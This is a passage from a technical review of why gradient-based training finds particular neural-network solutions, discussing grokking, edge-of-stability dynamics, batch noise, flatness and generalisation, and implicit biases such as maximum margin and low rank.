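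Fan and colleagues measured local volume during grokking and got what looks like the opposite result. They trained networks on about a third of the examples of arithmetic modulo 97, and measured the region where the training loss stayed below 0.01. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss barely changed and test accuracy rose greatly, but the region became much smaller. It shrank steadily, even while test accuracy was flat. This steady shrinking counts against the idea that training wanders among small regions that generalize poorly until it happens on a large one that generalizes well. Fan and colleagues suggest that the final networks implement simple algorithms even though they are sharp in parameter space.

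Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, measured total volume instead. They applied a version of the Wang-Landau method combined with molecular dynamics to one-layer transformers learning arithmetic modulo 67 from half of the examples. Within set limits on the weights, they estimated the volume of networks with each combination of training loss and test accuracy. On the two tasks where grokking occurred, most of the volume at low training loss belonged to networks that generalised well. On a third task, which trained networks never learned, the typical low-loss network did not generalise either.

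They found that volume did not dip between the memorising and generalising networks, and concluded that grokking is not a first-order phase transition, such as water freezing, in which a system has to cross a barrier. They compare it to glass forming, when a liquid cools too fast, gets stuck in a disordered state and then settles very slowly. In their view, training lowers the loss so quickly that the network gets stuck in a memorising state, which it leaves slowly because the gradients there are small.

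The missing dip doesn't rule out obstacles in parameter space. The measurement groups together all networks with the same loss and accuracy, so the intermediate networks it counts may lie far from the memorising network that training found. Zhang and colleagues almost eliminated the delay by using a different optimiser, which is a stronger sign that the delay comes from the optimiser. Their experimental optimiser, WanD, adds noise and pushes the network away from loss values it has already visited. It reached good test accuracy after about 2,000 steps, roughly as many as AdamW needed, but with hardly any gap between memorising and generalising. So far they have tested it only on arithmetic, where it can be unstable.

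### Do the three studies measure the same thing?

| Study | Quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cullen and colleagues | Rate at which local volume shrinks with the threshold | Rises, then falls as the network generalises |
| Fan and colleagues | Local volume at a loss threshold of 0.01 | Falls throughout |
| Zhang and colleagues | Total volume at each training loss and test accuracy | Larger for networks that generalise |

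The three studies measure different quantities, so their results can all be true. Suppose that, at threshold c, the region around a memorising network has volume c¹⁰⁰ and the region around a generalising one has volume 10⁻¹⁵⁰ × c⁵⁰. The generalising network then has the lower λ, 50 against 100. But at a threshold of 0.01, its region has volume 10⁻²⁵⁰, smaller than the memorising region's 10⁻²⁰⁰. If there are 10⁶⁰ times as many generalising regions as memorising ones, their total volume is still ten billion times larger. Below a threshold of 0.001, each generalising region is larger than each memorising one.

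Cullen and colleagues saw something like this in their networks. They tracked the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which measures average curvature. It rose and fell with λ until the networks generalised, but then began to rise again while λ kept falling, so the networks were becoming sharper in some directions and more degenerate overall.

No one has measured all three quantities in the same training run, so this is only a possible reconciliation. The studies used different architectures and moduli. Fan and colleagues also scaled distances by the size of the weights, which can change during training.

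Of the three results, the one on total volume bears most directly on the volume hypothesis, and it supports the claim that generalising solutions take up most of the volume of parameters that fit the training data on these tasks. But if training had sampled fitting networks in proportion to total volume, it would have found generalising ones from the start. AdamW found memorising networks first, although they make up a tiny share of the volume, so stopping training at that point would have given a solution that the volume hypothesis does not predict.

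Volume may not be needed to explain the delay. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir study gradient descent in the limit of very small steps, with weak weight decay. They prove that training first converges to a set of solutions as if there were no weight decay, then drifts slowly along that set towards smaller weights. The drift begins later when weight decay is weaker. If the solutions with smaller weights generalise better, this produces grokking. WanD found networks that generalised with much larger weights than those usually associated with avoiding grokking, so small weights are not necessary to generalise on modular addition. They could still be why ordinary training with weight decay eventually generalises.

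## Step size, gradient noise and flat minima

The measures of volume and degeneracy describe the solutions available to training, but not how an optimiser moves among them. SGD's finite step size and the noise from estimating each gradient on a small batch both push it away from sharp minima. This differs from choosing solutions by volume, and the resulting flatness does not reliably predict test error.

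### The stability limit

Suppose the loss has the shape of a bowl with curvature s. At a distance x from the bottom, the loss is ½sx² and its gradient is sx, so a step of gradient descent with step size η moves the network from x to

x − ηsx = (1 − ηs)x

If s is below 1/η, the network slides down one side of the bowl. If s is between 1/η and 2/η, the network overshoots the bottom at every step but lands closer to it each time. If s is above 2/η, each step lands further from the bottom than the last, and the network can't settle.

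With many parameters, the same calculation applies separately to each of the Hessian's perpendicular directions, so gradient descent can settle at a minimum only if the sharpness there is below 2/η. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate this with a bowl whose two curvatures are 20 and 1. With a step size of 0.09, the limit is 22.2 and training converges. Raising the step size to 0.11 lowers the limit to 18.2, so training still converges in the gentle direction but diverges in the steep one. Standard momentum, with 90% of each step carried over to the next, raises the limit to 3.8/η.

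In the two-weight model, the solution (3, 1/3) has a sharpness of 18.2. Training can settle there with a step size of 0.1, for which the sharpness limit is 20, but not with a step size of 0.2, for which the limit is 10. Suppose training starts nearby, at (3, 0.34), where the slope ab is 1.02 instead of 1. With a step size of 0.1, the error shrinks by about 18% at each step and the weights stay near (3, 1/3). With a step size of 0.2, the slope goes through 0.95, 1.14, 0.63, 1.96, −1.41, 4.89, 1.49 and 0.95 before settling at 1. The weights end at about (−0.84, −1.19), where the sharpness is 4.2.

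The large errors along the way are what made the solution flatter. Each step multiplies a² − b² by

1 − 4η²(ab − 1)²

and on the curve ab = 1, sharpness is lowest where a² = b². When the steps or the errors are tiny, this factor is almost exactly 1, so a² − b² hardly changes. When the errors are large, the two weights quickly become more equal in size.

The limit alone makes gradient descent differ from sampling by volume. If we draw the two weights from normal distributions with standard deviation 1, about 6% of the fitting volume has a sharpness above 10, and about 44% has a sharpness above 5. Gradient descent practically never settles at a sharpness above 10 with a step size of 0.2, or above 5 with a step size of 0.4.

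### Training at the edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness usually rises to the limit during training. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units on 5,000 CIFAR10 images, computing every gradient over all the images so that there was no batch noise. With a step size of 2/600, however, sharpness rose almost continually but never reached the limit of 600.

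With a step size of 0.01, sharpness rose to the limit of 200. The weights then began to bounce back and forth along the steepest direction, further each time, and after about 215 steps the training loss spiked. Training did not diverge, however, and the loss kept falling over the long run, with many short rises, while sharpness stayed at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability.

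In another run, they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. Sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new limit, so the larger step size had been keeping it down.

Avoiding the limit can require tiny steps. In a VGG network, a standard image model, trained on CIFAR10 by gradient descent with almost infinitely small steps, sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the limit at that sharpness would take a step size under 0.0009. Sharpness rises less in wider or shallower networks and on easier tasks, but nobody knows why it rises.

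These experiments used the full training set for every step. In SGD, sharpness does not level off at any particular value, although larger steps and smaller batches keep it lower. Cohen and colleagues say they do not claim any connection between sharpness and generalisation.

### Why bouncing lowers sharpness

To see why training recovers, picture a valley with the loss

L(x, y) = ½g(y)x²

where y is the position along the valley floor, x is the distance from the floor, and g(y) is the curvature across the valley. Gradient descent changes x by −ηg(y)x, which produces the bouncing. It also changes y by −½ηg′(y)x², where g′ is the rate at which the curvature changes along the valley. A network that is off the floor therefore moves towards the flatter part of the valley, whichever side it is on. Because this movement grows with the square of the distance, large bounces quickly bring the sharpness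 below 2/η, and the bounces then shrink. The slope of the loss raises the sharpness again, and the cycle repeats.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, turned this mechanism into a formula for the path of gradient descent with the bounces averaged out. When one direction is at the limit, the path follows

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

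where w is the list of parameters, S is the sharpness, and σ² is the average squared size of the bounces. The second term lowers the sharpness. The researchers did not calculate σ² by following each bounce. They reasoned that only one value keeps the sharpness at 2/η, and used that value. The result is the same as following the gradient of the loss after removing the part that would change the sharpness.

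They compared this path with gradient descent on a vision transformer (an image network) trained on part of CIFAR10. The two stayed close throughout training, and the formula also predicted the size of the bounces. A path calculated for infinitely small steps moved far from gradient descent once sharpness reached the limit. However, the derivation is informal and applies only to full-batch training. They leave a version for SGD as an open problem.

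This mechanism limits sharpness but does not necessarily lead to the flattest solution. How far below the limit training ends depends on the shape of the loss. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed a simple function on which gradient descent ends with a sharpness just under 2/η, as it often does in deep networks, and proved why this happens in a large region. They point out that on other simple problems, such as matrix factorisation, the final sharpness is often further below 2/η. The two-weight model is a small matrix factorisation, and its run with a step size of 0.2 ended at a sharpness of 4.2, well below the limit of 10.

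### Noise from small batches

Batch noise adds a second pressure, even when the sharpness is below the limit. Averaging over a batch of B examples divides the variance of the gradient's error by B. Each step multiplies that error by the step size η, so each step adds variance proportional to η²/B. The number of steps needed to cover the same stretch of training is proportional to 1/η, so the total variance is proportional to η/B. Doubling both the step size and the batch size therefore leaves the total unchanged. This is a first approximation. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) note in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* that the exact relation depends on the local curvature and other details of the loss.

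Gradient noise has the same effect in the valley as bouncing. It repeatedly pushes the network off the valley floor, where x is zero, and whenever x is not zero, the next step moves the network towards flatter ground.

With squared error, an example's gradient is its output error times the direction in parameter space that changes its output fastest. Near a good fit, these are also the directions in which the loss is curved, which is why this noise is stronger in steep directions. In the two-weight model, every gradient points straight across the curve ab = 1, so there is no noise along it. Ahmed and colleagues compared the variance of the batch gradient with the Fisher information matrix in small image networks and found a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, where 1 means that the two are proportional. But they compared only the values for individual parameters, not the correlations between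 parameters.

With squared error, batch noise vanishes at an interpolating solution because every output error is zero. Its effect therefore fades as a network fits its data. The effect persists if we add label noise, meaning a fresh random error in the labels at every step, unlike the fixed wrong labels in the random-label experiments.

Suppose the target slope in the two-weight model switches at random between 0.8 and 1.2, and the step size is 0.05. Each step then multiplies a² − b² by 1 − 4η²(ab − y)², where y is the current target. Even a network with a slope of exactly 1 misses the target by 0.2, so a² − b² shrinks by at least 0.04% per step on average. If training starts at (3, 1/3), a² − b² falls from 8.9 to below 0.17 on average within 10,000 steps, and the sharpness falls from 18.2 to about 4.0, the lowest possible value. The slope stays close to 1 throughout, so the network moves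 along the set of solutions.

When a network has many steep directions, label noise keeps it off the valley floor by about the same amount in each. The resulting pushes add up and move training towards solutions with lower total curvature, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. This argument assumes small steps and a loss near its minimum. Cohen and colleagues say in their paper on central flows that theories of SGD's average path have the same restriction.

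### Why this is not sampling by volume

Flat regions have more volume than sharp ones of the same length, so a drift towards flatness may look like sampling by volume. Whether it is sampling by volume depends on the noise, as with the two-parameter loss discussed earlier.

Suppose first that the noise has the same strength T in every direction. The network's position across the valley then has variance T/g(y), and the average push along the valley is −½Tg′(y)/g(y). (Di Carlo and colleagues use this model but omit the factor ½.) In the long run, the probability of finding the network at y is proportional to 1/√g(y). The width of the low-loss region is also proportional to 1/√g(y), so in this case the network does sample by volume. For example, a stretch with four times the curvature is half as wide, and the network spends half as much time there per unit of length.

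If the noise across the valley grows with the curvature and there is no noise along the floor, the spread across the valley is the same everywhere and the push along the floor is proportional to −g′(y). No noise scatters the network back towards the sharper parts, so it moves to the nearest point of lowest curvature and stays there, even if little volume surrounds that point. In the two-weight model, label noise brings stable runs to a sharpness of about 4, although 44% of the fitting volume has a sharpness above 5.

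Ahmed and colleagues assume noise shaped like the Fisher matrix but arrive at a probability proportional to e^(−BL/η), which fits noise of equal strength in every direction. They acknowledge that their probability for each basin depends only on the Hessian, and that the Fisher matrix enters the formula when they rewrite it algebraically. Their theorem therefore doesn't show that realistic SGD noise leads to sampling by volume or to a preference for their measure of flatness.

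### Curvature barriers between solutions

Di Carlo and colleagues looked for the push towards flatter regions in real networks. Different training runs usually end at different solutions, but researchers can often find a curved path of low loss between two of them. SGD rarely moves along such paths, even though there seems to be no loss barrier to stop it.

In one study, a search algorithm found low-loss paths between Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR10 from different random starts. The loss along a path was often lower than at its ends, but the curvature rose sharply away from the ends, whether measured by the largest eigenvalue or by the sum of all eigenvalues.

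Next, they started networks partway along a path and trained them with SGD, moving them back to the nearest point on the path after every 15 steps. The networks drifted to the nearer end, sometimes even though the loss rose along the way. They drifted faster with smaller batches and larger step sizes, as we would expect if noise caused the drift. Adam and momentum strengthened the effect. The researchers call the rises in curvature entropic barriers. SGD could cross one in principle but is extremely unlikely to.

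In a further experiment, pairs of networks shared the first part of their training and then saw the data in different orders. The longer this shared part was, the lower the loss was on the straight line between their final positions. The rise in curvature along that line outlasted the rise in loss, which suggests that curvature matters more late in training.

The search algorithm finds only some of the many possible paths, and the researchers acknowledge that this could bias the results. Also, SGD had chosen the ends of each path but not the points between them, so if it favours flat points, the ends will tend to be flatter than their surroundings. Without the correction every 15 steps, the networks left the path, so the experiment does not show where unrestricted SGD would go.

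Di Carlo and colleagues suggest that entropic barriers may keep SGD away from networks that fit the data but generalise badly, though they did not test this. Such barriers would help explain why SGD does not find these networks even when low-loss paths connect them to ones that generalise well.

### Large batches and training without batch noise

If batch noise leads to flat minima and flat minima generalise well, large batches should harm generalisation. Nitish Keskar and colleagues popularised this idea in 2017 with work that Ahmed and colleagues describe as influential evidence that large batches tend to lead SGD to sharp minima and small batches to flat ones. In later measurements of local volume and the learning coefficient, smaller batches also led to larger or more degenerate regions and higher test accuracy.

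*Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (Wu, Zhu and E, 2017) provides evidence about the size of the benefit. Wu, Zhu and E removed batch noise by computing each gradient over the whole training set of 10,000 MNIST images. The table shows average test accuracy over six runs.

| Network | Whole training set | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| mLeNet | 97.75% | 98.52% |
| LeNet | 97.85% | 97.87% |
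| sNIN | 96.89% | 98.41% |

Small batches cut the third network's test error from 3.1% to 1.6% but made no difference for the second. Wu and colleagues also used a form of poisoning to produce networks that fitted the training data but did no better than guessing on new images. Removing batch noise did not produce networks nearly that bad. They concluded that noise explains small differences among good solutions, but not why training avoids the bad ones.

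This is good evidence that networks can generalise without batch noise, at least on an easy task. It doesn't show that flatness is irrelevant, because full-batch gradient descent also takes finite steps, which limit how sharp its solutions can be. Testing whether that limit matters would require training with steps so small that it never applies.

Wu and colleagues' own explanation was the conjecture, mentioned earlier, that good minima have much larger basins of attraction than bad ones.

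### Does flatness predict test error?

One reason to expect flat solutions to generalise is that flatness can limit how strongly a network's outputs respond to its input. Changing a hidden unit's bias affects the unit in the same way as a suitable change in the input, so if the outputs hardly respond to the biases, they can respond strongly to the input only if the input weights are large. For networks with one hidden layer, Wu and colleagues proved that when the training error is small, low curvature with respect to the biases and small input weights together limit how fast the output changes with the input. A network whose output changes slowly is less likely to isolate individual training examples.

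This bound depends on the size of the weights as well as on flatness. The rescaling argument had already shown that a sharp solution can generalise well. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, proved that a very flat solution can generalise badly.

Logistic loss is the two-class version of cross-entropy. An example's loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is positive if the network predicts the labeled class and grows with its confidence in that class. The curvature of this function is 0.25 at a margin of 0, about 0.00005 at 10, and about 0.000000002 at 20. A network that fits every training label with extreme confidence is therefore in a very flat region of the loss, whether or not the labels are correct. This is also why Cohen and colleagues saw sharpness fall at the end of training with cross-entropy.

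Qiao and Wang placed n training points at equal distances on a line, with any labels at all. They constructed a ReLU network with one hidden layer that gives every point its label with margin γ. Its sharpness is at most a constant times

(n²γ + 1)e^(−γ)

For 100 points, this expression is about 4.5 when γ is 10 and about 0.00000003 when γ is 30. We can therefore make the solution as flat as we like by making the network confident enough. If some labels are wrong, the network has memorised them and is as confident about them as about the correct ones. By contrast, earlier work showed that with squared error, every solution in the same kind of network that fits noisy labels exactly must be sharp.

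They also proved that flatness helps under further conditions. Suppose the network's test loss approaches the best possible value, however slowly, as the number of training examples, n, grows. If the network is also flat, has bounded outputs, and fits the training data at least as well as the true function does, then its excess test loss falls roughly as n^(−2/5), which is close to the best achievable rate. This result holds only in the middle of the range of inputs where the true class is uncertain.

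In experiments with 400 hidden units and up to 400 noisy examples, gradient descent did not end at the flat solutions that generalise badly, especially when there were many examples. Something besides flatness must therefore keep training away from them, though Qiao and Wang do not prove that gradient descent always avoids them. Step sizes of 0.8 and 1 led to simpler functions than a step size of 0.01.

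Ahmed and colleagues proposed a measure that divides curvature by the Fisher information, intending it to predict generalisation more reliably than plain sharpness. On MNIST, as they expected, the measure rose from 388 to 71,656 and test accuracy fell from 98.5% to 97.7% as the batch size went from 32 to 512. The results for a small convolutional network on CIFAR10, listed in the table from flattest to sharpest, were different.

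| Step size | Batch size | Fisher-based sharpness | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 128 | 95,287 | 60.9% |
| 0.01 | 32 | 128,412 | 77.3% |
| 0.05 | 128 | 148,640 | 74.8% |
| 0.01 | 128 | 386,247 | 80.3% |
| 0.01 | 512 | 802,797 | 76.6% |
| 0.001 | 128 | 1,176,416 | 71.7% |

The flattest network was the least accurate, and the most accurate was intermediate in flatness. Ahmed and colleagues explain that training with a step size of 0.1 was unstable and never converged properly. This is plausible, but it means the networks in the table fit the training data to different degrees, so comparing them reveals little about the choice among networks that all fit.

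It is also unclear whether the new measure improves on plain total curvature. Across the three batch sizes on each data set, it was between about 430 and 500 times the total curvature, so both measures ranked the networks in the same order. But on CIFAR10, the new measure rated Adam's solutions flatter than SGD's, while total curvature rated SGD's flatter, and SGD had slightly higher test accuracy, 80.3% against 79.4%. The theoretical link to generalisation also has a problem. Ahmed and colleagues' bound on the gap between test and training loss gets smaller as their sharpness increases, which is the opposite of what they say it shows.

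## How the starting point and the path of training select a solution

Even without noise, and with steps too small to overshoot, training does not reach solutions in proportion to their volume. The architecture, loss and data determine a single path from each starting point. Researchers have worked out where these paths end in a few simple models, and the endpoint depends on the starting point in only some of them. Either way, training can end at a solution that a random draw would almost never produce.

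### A quantity that training leaves unchanged

Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. In the two-weight model, where the loss is (ab − 1)², it changes the weights at the rates

da/dt = −2(ab − 1)b and db/dt = −2(ab − 1)a

So a² and b² both change at the rate −4(ab − 1)ab, which is why a² − b² keeps its starting value.

If training starts at (3, 0), a² − b² stays at 9, so a can never reach zero. The only fitting solution with a positive a and this difference is about (3.02, 0.33), so training has to end there. The sharpness there is about 18.4. When we draw the weights with standard deviation 1, solutions at least that sharp make up only about 0.4% of the fitting volume, but their small volume has no effect on the path. Training from (0.1, 0) ends almost exactly at (1, 1), where sharpness is 4.

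Vardi describes a similar rule for fully connected networks with activations such as the ReLU. For any differentiable loss, gradient flow preserves the difference between the sums of squared weights in neighbouring layers. Rescaling two layers changes this difference, so the starting point restricts which rescaled copies of a network training can reach. If the starting weights are small, the sums for neighbouring layers stay roughly equal during training.

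In the two-weight model, the starting point affects only which copy of one function training finds. In other models it also affects the function.

### Small and large starting weights

A diagonal linear network shows how the starting point and the path of training select a solution. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where each wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ². If all four parameters start at the same value α, then w₁ and w₂ are both zero, so the untrained network outputs zero whatever α is.

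We train it on one example, with inputs (1, 2) and target 2. Any pair with w₁ + 2w₂ = 2 fits. As gradient flow reduces the error, it multiplies each u by a growing factor and divides the matching v by the same factor, so the product uv stays at α². The factor grows faster for the second input because that input is larger. Solving the equations gives these results:

| Starting value α | Final w₁ | Final w₂ | Largest growth of any parameter |
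|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 100-fold |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 10-fold |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.2% |

All four networks started with the same function and fit the same example, but for the new input (1, 0) the first predicts 0.01 and the last predicts 0.40. According to Vardi, as α goes to zero, training this kind of network generally finds the fitting solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, |w₁| + |w₂|, which tends to use few inputs. Training finds the one with the smallest sum of squares as α grows, and this spreads the weight across inputs.

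The last column shows why. With α = 10 the parameters barely move, so the output's response to each parameter stays almost constant and the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Researchers call this the lazy or kernel regime, and the neural tangent kernel describes it. With α = 0.01 the responses change greatly, which researchers call feature learning. Vardi notes that feature learning seems crucial to the success of deep learning and that the kernel regime does not capture it. A large initialization can also lower test accuracy, as it did for SGD in the dispute over Guess and Check.

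In this model, volume is a good guide to training when the starting weights are small and a very poor one when they are large. If we draw the four parameters from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.01 and keep only the draws that fit, almost all of them lie close to w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1, because that solution needs the smallest parameters. Training from small weights also ends near this solution, as the table shows. With standard deviation 10, more than half of the fitting draws have w₂ above 10 or below −10, whereas gradient flow from α = 10 gives w₂ = 0.80.

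### Finite steps and noise in diagonal networks

A finite step no longer preserves uv. If the loss is half the squared error, a step of size η on an example with error r multiplies the product for an input x by

1 − 4η²r²x²

Each step with a large error therefore has an effect similar to starting from a smaller α, and so moves the solution towards using fewer inputs. This fits Vardi's report that label noise leads SGD to sparse solutions in these networks even when the starting weights are large.

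In *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues (2026) proved that, for SGD with steps of ordinary size, the randomness in quantities such as test loss and total curvature averages out as the number of inputs grows. Separate runs then follow nearly the same curve, which one can calculate without training anything. In their simulations, this calculation stayed accurate as the step size rose, while approximations that assume tiny steps got worse. Larger steps also produced sudden jumps in the loss, along with marked drops in curvature.

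The theorem assumes uncorrelated, normally distributed inputs and a fresh example at every step. If every input varies, only one linear function has zero loss on such data, so the theorem describes how SGD approaches that function, not how it would choose among the many that fit a finite training set. On that choice, García Malaxechebarría and colleagues cite earlier work on sparse regression, in which large steps improved the solutions of SGD but worsened those of full-batch gradient descent. The effect of step size on the solution can therefore depend on the noise, and studying either one alone may give the wrong answer.

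### Maximum margin

For linear classifiers trained with logistic loss on separable data, the starting point eventually stops mattering. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent converges to the direction of the maximum-margin separator, the separating boundary farthest from its nearest training example.

No finite weights give zero logistic loss, so the weights grow without limit while the loss falls. An example with a large margin m contributes a gradient roughly proportional to e^(−m). If two examples have margins of 10 and 12, the first contributes a gradient about 7 times as large (for inputs of the same length). Once the weights have doubled, the margins are 20 and 24, and the first gradient is about 55 times as large. In the end only the examples with the smallest margins affect the direction of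 the weights, and a direction built from those examples alone is the maximum-margin one.

To compare this with random drawing, take a classifier without an intercept and two training examples in the plane, both in the positive class. One example has length 1 and points along the horizontal axis, at 0°. The other has length 0.4 and points at 60°. A weight vector classifies both correctly if it points anywhere between −30° and 90°. If weights are drawn at random from a distribution that favours no direction, those that fit are spread evenly over this range. But gradient descent always ends at 60°, because the shorter example limits the margin.

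The theorem holds for every starting point, provided that a linear classifier can separate the data, the step size is small enough, and the loss has an exponential tail, as logistic loss does. With squared error, a linear model instead ends at the fitting solution nearest to its starting point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the results differ because regression has solutions with finite weights, while separable classification has none, so only the direction of its weights can converge.

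Convergence to the final direction is extremely slow. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, but the distance from that direction usually falls only as 1/ln t. If the distance were exactly 1/ln t, reaching 0.1 would take about 22,000 steps and reaching 0.05 about 485 million. The starting point can therefore still matter when training stops. Vardi cites work on diagonal networks in which the starting point matters even at a loss of 10⁻¹⁰.

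Slow convergence may explain why continued training often helps long after a network fits its data. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR10 for 4,000 passes. Between passes 400 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003 and the error on held-out images fell from 9.1% to 8.9%. But the loss on those images rose from 0.77 to 1.18, because the growing weights made the network more confident in its remaining mistakes.

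The guarantee is weaker for deeper networks. Vardi describes results for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every parameter by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Once gradient flow reaches a low enough loss, the direction of the parameters converges to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for maximum margin, but this point need not be even a local maximum. *Position* (2026) cites experiments on MNIST and CIFAR in which margins kept growing after the networks fitted the data. Networks with residual connections are not homogeneous, and their bias is poorly understood.

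### Low rank, and whether a norm describes it

The best-studied case with squared error is matrix factorisation, in which gradient descent reconstructs a matrix from a few measurements. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, reconstructed symmetric 50-by-50 matrices of rank two from 300 measurements. Such a matrix has 1,275 independent entries, and nothing limited the rank of the answer. Gradient descent still came close to the true matrix if it started near zero and took small steps.

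They conjectured that, of the tables that fit the measurements, it finds the one with the smallest nuclear norm. A table can be written as a sum of row-and-column patterns, each with a strength called a singular value, and the nuclear norm is the sum of these values. They proved the conjecture only for measurements whose matrices commute (any two give the same product in either order), and only in the limit where the step size and starting weights approach zero.

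Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, found evidence that gradient descent does not always minimize the nuclear norm. On 100-by-100 tables, it approached the smallest nuclear norm when many entries were known. When few were known, it found tables with a higher nuclear norm and a lower effective rank, a measure of how many patterns contribute substantially. This effect was stronger when they multiplied three matrices instead of two.

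Their explanation is that strong patterns grow faster than weak ones. In a product of N matrices, a pattern of strength σ grows at a rate proportional to σ^(2 − 2/N). If one pattern is ten times as strong as another, and strengthening either would reduce the loss at the same rate, the stronger one grows 10 times as fast with two matrices, about 22 times as fast with three, and nearly 100 times as fast with very many.

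Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, showed that no norm can describe the bias in general. Their example is a two-by-two table with top row ?, 1 and bottom row 1, 0, where ? is the missing entry. Any finite value for the missing entry gives a table of rank two, but the larger the value, the closer the table is to rank one. The determinant is the missing entry times the bottom-right entry, minus the product of the other two. Gradient flow cannot change the determinant's sign, so if it starts positive, it stays positive. When the bottom-right entry has fallen to 0.01 and the other two entries are close to 1, the missing entry must therefore be above about 100. As the loss goes to zero, the missing entry goes to infinity, and so does every norm of the table.

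About half of random starts have a positive determinant, so on this task the sign at the start decides whether the theorem applies. The theorem also assumes gradient flow and layers that start balanced. Razin and Cohen's proof that the loss reaches zero covers only two matrices and one special kind of start, though the loss also approached zero in their experiments.

Low rank therefore describes the bias better than any norm does, and the bias towards it explains why gradient descent beats random sampling in wide factorisations. This bias may not extend to ordinary networks. Razin and Cohen saw a similar tendency in one family of non-linear models, but Vardi cites a proof that gradient flow does not favour low-rank weights in two-layer ReLU networks, at least on small data sets.

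### Simple solutions first

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, explain the low-rank tendency by the order in which training learns. In the simplest case every entry of the table is known, and each pattern starts with the same small strength α. A pattern whose true strength is μ then has the strength

σ(t) = αμ / (α + (μ − α)e^(−2μt))

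at time t. Suppose the true strengths are 4, 2 and 1, and α is one millionth. The patterns reach half their true strength at times 1.9, 3.6 and 6.9. At time 2.5 the learned strengths are 3.97, 0.02 and 0.0001, so the table has almost exactly rank one. With α = 0.1 the three times are 0.46, 0.74 and 1.10, and the stages overlap.

When entries are missing, training may fit the known ones before the later patterns have grown. Li and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions, gradient flow from infinitely small starting weights matches a procedure that looks for a solution of rank one, then rank two, and so on, until one fits the known entries. They used this result to build a counterexample to the nuclear-norm conjecture. With three or more matrices, the starting weights do not have to be nearly as small.

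The same mechanism can determine which of two solutions of similar volume training finds. Suppose either of two features could fit the data alone, and both start at one millionth of the strength they need and grow exponentially. If the first grows twice as fast, then by the time it fits the data, the second has reached only a thousandth of its required strength, and it stops growing because no error is left. Even if the second feature's solutions had three times the volume, so that a random draw would favour them, training would still find a solution that uses the first.

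This may be why the networks that Shah and colleagues studied ignored complex features that predicted better than simple ones. The language model that Hoogland and colleagues tracked also learned to use single tokens before longer sequences. Neither study measured the volumes of the alternative solutions, so we cannot yet separate the effect of learning order from that of volume in these networks.

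### Rare clusters of solutions

The clearest evidence against using the number of solutions to predict which one training finds comes from networks with two-valued weights, like those of Pakman and colleagues, where that number is well defined. The simplest such network is the binary perceptron, which is a single neuron.

*Entropic Gradient Descent Algorithms and Wide Flat Minima* (Pittorino, Lucibello and colleagues, 2021) summarises a series of studies of shallow networks by Carlo Baldassi and others. These networks have wide regions where many neighbouring parameter settings fit the data, even random data. Relatively simple algorithms find these regions, although other minima are exponentially more numerous.

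Suppose a network has 10¹⁰⁰ scattered solutions and 10⁶⁰ packed into dense clusters. A solution drawn at random would come from a cluster about once in 10⁴⁰ draws. An algorithm that regularly ends in a cluster is therefore not choosing regions in proportion to their volumes, because the scattered solutions have a greater combined volume.

A plausible reason is that an algorithm that changes the weights a little at a time gets no guidance towards an isolated solution, because the settings around it fit the data badly. Dense clusters of solutions are easier to approach because nearby settings already fit fairly well. Replicated SGD, one of the methods that Pittorino and colleagues tested, is designed to find such clusters. It trains several copies of a network while pulling them towards their average, so the copies can all fit the data only where good solutions lie close together. It improved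 test accuracy on standard image networks.

The evidence for rare clusters is mostly calculations from statistical physics, supported by numerical experiments. It does not amount to a theorem about SGD in deep networks with continuous weights. Pittorino and colleagues note that computing the density of solutions around a network is still an open problem for general architectures.

### Different optimisers, different solutions

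Changing the rule for each step can also change the solution. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) studied this for steepest descent, which takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for a given step length. Gradient descent is steepest descent with the usual length, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. On separable data, other measures of length lead to other maximum-margin separators. The table applies this to the two examples at 0° and 60°.

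| Each step changes | Length of a step | Final direction |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight by the same amount | Largest change | 45° |
| Each weight in proportion to its gradient | Usual length | 60° |
| Only the weight with the largest gradient | Sum of absolute changes | 67° |

All three classifiers fit the data, but they label some new inputs differently. For instance, the first labels an input at 140° negative, while the other two label it positive.

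Soudry and colleagues compared optimisers on 16 points in the plane. Neither momentum nor computing gradients on random batches changed the direction that gradient descent approached. Adam also classified every point correctly, but after two million passes it had not converged to the maximum-margin separator. For AdaGrad, an older method that also adapts the step size for each parameter, the final direction can depend on the starting point and the step size. Results about gradient descent therefore may not carry over to networks trained with Adam.

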